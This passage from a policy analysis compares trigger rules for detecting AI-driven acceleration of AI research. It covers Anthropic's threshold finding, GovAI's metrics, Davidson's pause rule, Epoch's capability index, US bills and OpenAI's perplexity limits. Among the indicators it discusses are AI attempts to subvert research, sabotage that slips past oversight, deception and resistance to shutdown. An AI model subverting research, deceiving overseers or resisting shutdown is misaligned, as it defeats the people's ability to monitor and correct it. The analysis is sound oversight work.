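| November 2 | It had missed one in this way before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Between the last two filings, no new model had to show a doubled pace, but METR had published the results of its deeper assessment on November 5. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If capabilities normally grew 9-fold in a year, that range would mean growth of 17-fold to 729-fold. On this evidence, an observed doubling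 was about as likely as not, and AI was easily a plausible cause. METR's baseline also includes most of 2025, so the faster pace of that year does not account for the result.

Anthropic was right to use the forecast, because it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after the fact. But nobody outside can check the decision, because the filing does not name the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. An observed doubling leaves data that an auditor can examine later. When a doubling is only expected, Anthropic could give an auditor a dated forecast and publish it once the models are out, which would show whether the trigger had fired for good reasons.

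### What the trigger sets off

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models systematically for misalignment. It also plans to make its internal search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bug bounties. It had launched the security projects by April. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to completing the list and that completing it would not be enough.

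The policy also sets out what every frontier developer should do at this point, such as making a strong argument that not even its own executives could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally, and it promises to delay development only under further conditions. One is that it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is that all such competitors can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The delay therefore depends on an all-of rule on top of the threshold, and clear evidence of a lead will be rare in a close race. In August, when the estimated acceleration was already close to 2, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

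The usual response is security work, logging and reporting, so a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's threshold is strict for a response this mild. If a miss does more harm than 57 such false alarms, the earlier example supports dropping the attribution condition for these duties and keeping it for a delay.

The November finding also exposed a mismatch between the threshold and its consequences. The threshold concerns the company's pace, but the duties to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, and version 3.1 uses the same term for its mandatory outside review of heavily redacted reports. Anthropic has now met the threshold without designating any existing model as the one that crossed it, so it could argue that these duties begin only when such a model arrives. It wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy could close this gap by applying the duties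 to the company's most capable internal model from the day of the finding.

Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses, may be sensible. Two candidates, based on its own figures, are a CoBench score of 60% and a Claude-led share of work of 20%. If each had required an outside review, Model 2's score would have triggered one by July, at least three months before Anthropic reported that it had met the main threshold. The share of work would have triggered one by August, at least two months before that report.

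## Proposals for government triggers built on reported indicators

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether their triggers have fired, mostly on evidence that outsiders can't see. A government that wants its own trigger must choose which figures companies have to report and how to combine them. Since 2025, researchers have worked hard on choosing the figures, but most have not proposed a rule for combining them.

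### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The most detailed list is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), by Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI. The list groups fourteen metrics by how a company would collect them.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI scores on research tasks; 2. AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams; 3. tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; 4. tests for misaligned behaviour; 5. yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
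| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity; 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time; 9. defects in AI-produced work; 10. attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance; 12. how compute is divided among uses; 13. compute as a share of research spending; 14. what AI may do without human approval |

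Ten of the metrics bear on how far AI has automated research, and five of those also bear on the pace of progress. The other four (3, 4, 9 and 10) concern only oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. A trigger that counted how many of the fourteen had risen would therefore mix up whether research is speeding up with whether oversight is weakening.

Chan and colleagues call the metrics "most useful in combination", but give only one example. If companies use AI more in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, while defects in AI-produced work also rise, that "could raise significant concerns". This is an all-of rule with two signals, but it doesn't specify how large the rises must be, over what period, or what should happen next. The paper sets no thresholds for any of the metrics and gives no rule for combining the whole set.

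The example also combines signals for an unusual reason, which is that its two metrics measure different parts of a danger: how much depends on AI's work and how often that work is wrong. In a two-of-three rule for self-acceleration, the signals measure the same thing in different ways, and agreement makes an error less likely. Suppose the share of major decisions that rest on AI analysis rises from 10% to 20%, and the share of analyses with a defect rises from 2% to 4%. The share of decisions that rest on a defective analysis then quadruples, from 0.2% to 0.8%. An all-of rule would catch this, but a threshold on the product of the two metrics would be better because it would also catch a very large rise in only one metric.

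A second difficulty is that the pace of research could change a lot while the metrics change only a little. Research might be almost fully automated but still be held up while people choose its direction. If AI does almost instantly what used to be 95% of the work, the remaining human work limits research to 20 times its old speed. At 98%, the limit is 50 times. An index of automation would have risen by only three points, so thresholds near the top of the index need to be close together.

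Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending. They classify none of these as tracking the pace of progress, so a government that collected only these four would have no signal that progress was speeding up. It should also collect the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which they rate as moderately to highly feasible to measure.

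### Who should report, and what

By September 2026 a larger group, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, had turned this into a policy proposal. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover AI's use in a company's own research or does not specify which indicators to report. They want governments to consider requiring three kinds of information:

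- How likely a runaway loop is. The split of research spending among people, experiments and AI agents would help to estimate r, the returns to research effort.
- Whether it has begun. This includes the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
- Whether people remain in control. This includes how companies oversee their research agents and what incidents have occurred.

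The proposal's only combining rule decides which companies should face stricter reporting and audits. Under this any-of rule, a company would qualify if its systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed "some meaningful threshold" of that ability, which the proposal does not specify. The proposal has no rule for when the reported figures should lead to action. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Publishing the thresholds and the combining rule in advance would make that harder.

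*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on its July 2025 workshop, marks three candidate indicators as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. The first two match the capability and speed-up signals, but agent compute share gets neither mark. The report also orders research tasks on a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and expect that data on them might arrive only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

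### Two thresholds that are not triggers

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, do define thresholds. Their paper came out of a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Threshold One, at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", is a single comparison:

loss from giving up AI agents > loss from laying off half the engineers and researchers

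The trigger compares two losses of productivity in a company's software research, one from removing its AI agents and the other from losing half its human staff. No company will run either experiment, so an assessor has to estimate both. If human and agent labour add up, agents cross the threshold when they contribute more than half as much as people do, or more than a third of the total. At OpenAI, where agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, an agent hour would have to be worth about a sixth of a human hour. The threshold is higher if agents need people to direct them, because losing half the staff would then also make the agents less useful.

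Threshold Two concerns rapid improvement, and is an all-of rule with four conditions. AI agents must be able to reach catastrophic capabilities:

- quickly, for example within a year;
- at a scale that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training;
- with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

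A rule that requires every condition to hold can go unmet even when forecasts like these rate each condition as likely. If an assessor is 80% confident in each of four independent conditions, the chance that all four hold is 41%. A panel of such assessors would find the threshold crossed if it voted on each condition separately, but not if it voted on all four together. The rule should therefore state which question the assessors must answer.

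Clymer and colleagues suggest several indicators of Threshold One: how much code agents write on their own, how well agents do tasks that take researchers weeks, and staff opinions. They add others for Threshold Two: the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They don't combine these indicators, and they propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because predicting whether fast improvement will continue takes diverse evidence that is hard to specify in advance.

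They also describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare, so waiting until a threshold is crossed would be too late. If task length doubled every six months, a trigger based on it would have to fire at a sixteenth of the dangerous length to leave two years for preparation.

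### Davidson's warning signs

The most complete rule comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, addresses companies, not governments, and calls the work a rough research note. The danger in question is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. "Software" here means everything except more computing power, so it includes algorithms, data and better ways of using a finished model. A company should pause if

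[(Y and P) or (H and L) or E] and not M

where the letters stand for these conditions:

- Y: the company has made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less.
- P: AI is a plausible cause.
- H: the company has made one year's worth in six months or less.
- L: AI is highly likely to be the cause.
- E: AI can do enough research tasks on its own that it might soon triple the pace.
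- M: protective measures are in place, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the model.

Y and H both mean a doubled pace, but over periods of different lengths. Davidson uses the longer period to rule out a lucky streak, and accepts the shorter one when there is strong evidence that AI is responsible. Stronger evidence about the cause can therefore make up for weaker evidence about the pace, as in a compensatory index but without weights.

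This doubling is easier to reach than Anthropic's, which covers overall progress. In Anthropic's worked example, it would take progress of 27-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. By Cotra's square-root rule, it would take four times the research labour instead of nine times.

A long measuring period also delays the alarm. Suppose the pace jumps overnight from normal to three times normal, which is already the danger level. Y would become true after nine months and H after three months. Davidson adds E to guard against such a jump. One version of the test has ten research tasks, and the company could argue that an AI that can't do five of them won't speed up research much.

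The test must almost never miss, so it will often give false alarms. If the company doubts an alarm, it can pause and run a second check by giving a few employees access to the model and measuring how much it helps them. Likewise, Y alone should lead to at least a temporary pause while the company works out the cause. A government could use the same two-step design.

### Converging warnings

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Its seven indicators, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, concern loss of control rather than research automation, but the levels are useful here because they rise as findings converge. Several research findings on the same indicator can set Level 2, two or more indicators in the same system can set Level 3, and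 three or more in a single case can set Level 4.

If each indicator had a 10% false alarm rate and they were independent, a two-of-seven rule would have a false alarm rate of 15%, and a three-of-seven rule would have a rate of 2.6%. Requiring more indicators at each level is therefore a simple way to build a graded response. However, each level also lists other conditions joined by "and/or", which one official could read as an any-of rule and another as an all-of rule, so a legal trigger would have to specify which applies.

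### Laws and bills

No law covered here has a trigger tied to research automation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models but lets them choose the indicators. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes New York's RAISE Act as similar, with transparency and incident-reporting duties. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules fall short, citing both laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Toner and colleagues add that European law may not cover a company's internal use of AI outside the EU.

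The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would require a federal oversight plan that analyses test results on "automated AI development capabilities", according to the text on congress.wiki. The passage names a signal but sets no level that would trigger action.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, is the bill that comes closest to a trigger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with self-improving AI. The bill would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI systems, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight.

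These powers have no set trigger, because CAISI would decide when to use them and where to set the limits. A limit on growth has one advantage over the companies' thresholds, which is that it applies whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove that AI is responsible for the faster pace. But it would also restrain a company that had only bought more chips. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and a task length that doubles every six months grows eightfold in that time. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but a doubling in the pace of research might not meet their requirement of "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

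Other bills use different tests:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That comes too late for self-acceleration, which can happen while a model is still in internal use.
- The original FRONTIER Act, since revised, defined a critical safety incident by four independent triggers, three of which required no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. That is an any-of rule, but for incidents. Orders to restrict a model rested on imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows.
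- Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This is also an any-of rule, and both of its conditions concern harm.

Some legislators would instead start with a ban. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A ban still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide when AI that writes most of a company's code counts as improving itself.

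California's SB 27, from the same day, would instead limit the share of compute that goes to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). A limit like this applies all the time, so it needs no trigger, but regulators would need much the same records as they would to measure agent compute share.

### One set of signals, three triggers

The GovAI list contains enough to write a trigger that a government could use. This example uses four signals, each with an invented threshold.

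| Signal | GovAI metric | Passes when | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: coding capability | 1 | The best internal model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours | Outside tests of models before release |
| S: research speed-up | No exact match; 5 and 6 come closest | The compute needed for a given test score falls twice as fast as in a named past period | Scores and training compute for several models, plus staff surveys on the cause |
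| A: agent compute share | 12 | Research agents use 20% of compute | Records of computing jobs, labelled by purpose |
| O: oversight defects | 9 | Serious defects in AI-produced work rise by half in a year, with the same level of review | A random sample of AI-produced work, with its review history |

The three triggers are:

any-of: C or S or A or O

two-of-four: at least two of C, S, A and O

floor plus count: C, and at least two of S, A and O

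Under the any-of trigger, an auditor would need to check all four figures thoroughly, since one bad figure could set it off. The two-of-four trigger can tolerate one bad figure, but the figures must cover the same period, or a rise in March could combine with an unrelated one in November. The floor-plus-count trigger depends above all on C, so regulators need access to the best internal model. Testing the public one instead could delay the trigger by months.

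Coding suits the blocking floor because it rarely misses self-acceleration under the unequal rates used earlier and outsiders can measure it themselves. The other two original signals also keep their earlier rates. Oversight defects get a hit rate of 0.4, because good models can speed up research while defects fall, and a false alarm rate of 0.2, because poor models can cause defects without any speed-up. The table gives each trigger's hit rate followed by its false alarm rate, first with all four figures and then with agent compute share missing.

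| Trigger | All four reported | Missing figure counts as not passed | Missing figure counts as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.996 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.54 | Always fires |
| Two-of-four | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.54 |
| Floor plus count | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.004 | 0.72 / 0.10 |

Without the defect signal, a rule that requires any two of the other three signals has a hit rate of 0.86 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Adding defects as a fourth signal raises the hit rate by about 5 points and the false alarm rate by about 9. With a 5% prior, adding it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 31 times as bad as a false alarm. A government would do better to leave defects out of the count and use them to decide what to do once the trigger fires. If research is speeding up and defects are rising, the company needs more human review as well as closer inspection.

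A defect figure also gives companies a reason to review less carefully, because they would then find fewer defects. An outside reviewer should therefore draw the sample and check it.

### When a company does not report

If a missing figure counts as not passed, a company can block a trigger by withholding figures, and the strictest trigger is the easiest to block. Suppose coding and two other signals have passed. The company would have to withhold all three figures to stop the any-of trigger and two to stop two-of-four, but withholding any one of them would stop floor plus count. This is another reason to put the floor on a signal that the government can measure itself.

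Counting a missing figure as having passed its threshold prevents this, but it raises the false alarm rate of the two-of-four trigger from 19% to 54%. That rate may be acceptable for a reporting duty, but not for a pause. The any-of trigger would fire whenever a figure was missing, so it would in effect penalize not reporting.

A figure can also be missing for innocent reasons. Famine analysts face this problem in places where they can't carry out surveys. Chan and colleagues consider defect tracking the most demanding of their oversight metrics, because companies would first have to label which work AI produced. The law could give companies a fixed period to build each measurement, and treat a missing figure as having passed its threshold only after that period ends.

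Strict rules on missing data may also lead companies to share less or report false figures. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with government experience valued what companies already share informally, and warn that legal duties could leave company lawyers to decide what is disclosed. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation for fear of intervention. A false figure does more damage than a missing one because nobody knows to ask for the correct one. The government should therefore send inspectors to obtain a missing figure before it applies a rule that would trigger a pause. If the rule would trigger only extra reporting or an inspection, the government can immediately treat the missing figure as having crossed its threshold, because the company can end a false alarm by supplying the figure.

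## Capability indices: combining many scores into one number

The coding signal in these triggers uses one test, METR's time horizon. A regulator could instead combine scores from dozens of tests into a capability index and set the threshold on that. A trigger that uses an index as one of its signals then contains a second combining rule, inside the index, that most readers never see.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

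The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which solves two problems with individual benchmarks: good models soon reach the top score, and two models have often not been tested on the same benchmarks. For the second problem, the method borrows Item Response Theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

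Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model's expected score on it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

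The formula can compare models that share no test. A model tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72% has a capability of about 150, and a model tested only on WeirdML that scored 39% has a capability of about 140. The difficulties and slopes of the two tests have to come from other models that were tested on both, so Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

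Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the model, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

The formula determines the weights in this index, so nobody has to choose them. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near 145, since (0.21/0.08)² is about 7. For a model at 180, the expected ARC-AGI score is above 99.9%, so the test has almost no influence. Saturated tests therefore drop out of the index automatically, whereas Anthropic's assessment kept its saturated tests and the decision rested on a staff survey.

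The choice of benchmarks still implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and that their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The model also represents a system's ability as a single number. That works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

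Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious weakness for self-acceleration, because a model that excels at AI research but little else could get a low score. A high score can also mislead. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

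The index also overlaps with METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. A trigger that counted both would count nearly the same evidence twice.

### How to detect a change of slope

The level of the index is arbitrary, but a change in its growth is meaningful, because a slope twice as steep means progress twice as fast on the same scale. Epoch fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

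index = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + d after it. Epoch keeps only the models that set a record when they came out, tries 5,000 possible break dates, and picks the one that gives the smallest squared errors.

Epoch AI applied this to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. The best-fitting break date was April 8, 2024. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterward by 15.5, so growth became 1.85 times as fast. Because there were so few records, the 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

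A trend with a break fits the data better than a single straight line. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the version with a break scored better 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. But Epoch AI did not compare that version with a smooth curve, and it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. Two lines would also fit a steadily steepening curve better than one, so the method would place a break at a date when nothing in particular had happened.

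Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test the method as an alarm that triggers when the slope doubles. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without acceleration, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. If the prior probability of acceleration were 5%, only about 12% of alarms would be correct, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. If a two-of-three rule used signals with false alarm rates of 10% each, replacing one of them with this method would raise the rule's false alarm rate from about 3% to 8%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging cases to investigate.

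On the real data available in 2025, the same method gave a ratio of 1.95, so the alarm would not have gone off. Both this figure and Anthropic's 1.97 are too close to 2 to be conclusive.

### Why a steeper slope is not yet self-acceleration

In Ho and colleagues' model, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a steeper slope can be converted directly into the terms of Anthropic's threshold. If a normal year brings a 9-fold effective scale-up, a year with a slope 1.85 times as steep brings a 58-fold one. The index measures the doubling in Anthropic's rule but not its cause.

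Human researchers probably caused this break. Epoch notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The AI systems of April 2024 were not capable enough to double the pace of research. In the METR figures that Epoch uses, the longest time horizon at that point was under nine minutes.

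More computing power can also steepen the slope. To remove its effect, an assessor needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only roughly. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, but the range across three families of models runs from no fall to 50-fold. Even a precise figure would not show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from people.

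The choice of benchmarks can also change the slope of the index's trend line. Many benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can check, and a burst of training on such tasks would raise the index faster than it raised a model's usefulness to researchers.

So a change of slope can serve as the pace condition in a rule like Anthropic's or Davidson's, but the rule also needs separate evidence about the cause. The size of the measured increase depends on the baseline. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled by late 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025, which is roughly the period after Epoch's break. A 2023 baseline would probably have given a much larger increase.

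### The mathematics of compensation

Suppose three signals share a scale from 0 to 100, and a company's readings are 95, 20 and 35. Their arithmetic mean is 50, the same as for a second company with three readings of 50. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three readings, is about 40.5 for the first company and 50 for the second. The first company's minimum is 20 and its maximum is 95.

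All four belong to one family, the power means:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p) / 3)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a high reading can make up for a low one.

| p | Name | Result for 95, 20 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 20 |
| −10 | | 22.3 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 33.7 |
| Towards 0 | Geometric mean | 40.5 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 59.6 |
| 10 | | 85.1 |
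| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 95 |

Three readings of 50 give 50 in every row.

When all signals share a cut-off, the minimum and maximum at the ends of the table give two of the earlier rules. The minimum reaches the cut-off exactly when every signal does, so a threshold on the minimum is the all-of rule. The maximum reaches it when at least one signal does, so a threshold on the maximum is the any-of rule. More generally, the k-th highest reading reaches the cut-off exactly when at least k signals do, so a threshold on that reading is the k-of-n rule. A two-of-three rule is therefore a threshold on the middle reading, which is 35 here.

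Any power mean lies between the all-of and any-of rules, but that doesn't make it a looser or stricter version of two-of-three. With a cut-off of 45, the rules sort four companies like this:

| Readings | All-of (minimum) | Two-of-three (middle) | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Any-of (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 95, 20, 35 | No | No | No (40.5) | Fires (50) | Fires |
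| 95, 35, 35 | No | No | Fires (48.8) | Fires (55) | Fires |
| 95, 95, 5 | No | Fires | No (35.6) | Fires (65) | Fires |

In the last row, two signals are almost at the top of the scale, but one very low reading keeps the geometric mean below the cut-off. This is useful if the low reading correctly shows that nothing is happening, but if the reading is low because the company mislabelled its computing jobs, the error prevents the alarm from triggering.

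The running example shows how strong the veto is. The company's readings, divided by their thresholds, were 1.5 for task length, 0.8 for speed-up and 0.9 for agent compute share. Suppose relabelling cuts its reported compute share from 18% to 2%, which lowers that ratio from 0.9 to 0.1. Task length would then have to rise from 60 hours to 84 for the arithmetic mean to reach 1, and to 500 for the geometric mean to do so.

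### Weights are rates of exchange

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that weights in an additive index set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, though people usually take them to express importance. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Simple averaging gives both countries a 6, although their conditions are very different, while the geometric means are 2.1 and 6.

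In the running example, with equal weights, 4 extra hours of task length offset a speed-up of 1.8 instead of 2. With a weight of 0.6 on speed-up and 0.2 on each of the others, offsetting the same shortfall takes 12 extra hours. A committee would have little basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.5 as the weight on speed-up. It could at least debate whether 12 more hours on METR's tasks should offset that shortfall, and it might well conclude that no number of hours should.

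The handbook says that weights can measure importance only under a non-compensatory method. The method it describes compares countries in pairs. For each pair, the method adds up the weights of the indicators on which each country does better, regardless of how large the lead is. It then chooses the ranking that these comparisons support most.

A trigger can use this method by comparing the company with a hypothetical one that is exactly at every threshold. The alarm goes off if the signals on which the real company is ahead carry more than half the total weight. With three equally weighted signals, this is a two-of-three rule. If the speed-up signal has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the speed-up signal alone determines whether the alarm goes off.

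Comparing the company with its own previous quarter would be a mistake. Suppose its readings on three signals go from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 1), then (3, 1, 2), then back to (1, 2, 3). Two of the three signals rise every quarter, so a rule that fires when most signals have risen would fire three times in a row, even though the readings end where they began.

### The Human Development Index changes its mean

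The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index scores countries on health, education and income. Until 2010 it took the arithmetic mean of the three, so a country could make up for poor health with high income point for point. The *Human Development Report 2010* switched to the geometric mean, so that a poor result in any one area would pull the whole score down further.

The effect was large for Zimbabwe, whose 2010 scores work out to about 0.43 for health, 0.52 for education and 0.01 for income. Their arithmetic mean is 0.32, but their geometric mean is 0.14, which put Zimbabwe last of 169 countries.

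Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised the change in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). Ravallion calculated how much annual income the new index treats as equal to an extra year of life expectancy. If Y is income per person in dollars and L is life expectancy, the formula's 2010 settings give

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

The 2010 Human Development Index implicitly values an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, where income was $176 and life expectancy was 47. In the richest countries, the value is almost $9,000. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore raise its score with very slight economic growth. Ravallion argued that a different formula could limit how far gains in one component offset losses in another, without such extreme trade-offs. Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who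 had worked on the index, replied in 2011 that it measures what people are able to do and be, so the low figure reflects how much a little extra income matters to someone who has almost none.

The 50-cent figure comes mostly from where the income scale starts. Its zero point was $163, the lowest income on record, and Zimbabwe's income was just above that. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and near zero even a tiny absolute gain is a large proportional one.

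Research speed-up has the same difficulty, because its natural zero point is 1, where AI makes no difference. Dividing a speed-up of 1.6 by the threshold of 2 gives 0.8, and the company's geometric mean is 1.03, which fires the trigger. Measuring both from 1 instead gives 0.6, and the geometric mean drops to 0.93, which doesn't. The second scale has the advantage that the index is zero whenever AI has no effect. But a rise in speed-up from 1.01 to 1.02 would then raise the index by 26%, and no assessor can measure a difference that small. A geometric index needs a zero point well below any reading that could matter, plus a separate floor if the designer wants a veto.

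### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would need no combining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. If the model gives probability q to each piece of text (a "token") that actually comes next, then over N tokens

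loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

and perplexity is e^loss. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which in natural logarithms means an average probability of one half. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

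Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called on AI companies on November 30 to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

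Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after the text-prediction stage. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports the scores Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's own version of the capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports the losses.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
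| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Adding a limit on the index, say at 145, raises the question of how to combine the two. A rule that triggers when a model crosses either limit would stop both models, while a rule that requires crossing both would stop neither, because GPT-4.5 is below the index limit and o3 has not reached the loss limit. The phrase "perplexity and other measurements" does not specify which rule applies.

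Perplexity would also have missed the speedup in the index that Epoch found in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. A trigger that used both the index and perplexity could therefore catch advances in either stage of training.

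Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the number look worse with little effect on the model's usefulness. The geometric mean makes this easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. If such a model gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to one token in every thousand, its loss would rise by about 0.07, from 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window, to 0.76. The model would be nearly as useful as before.

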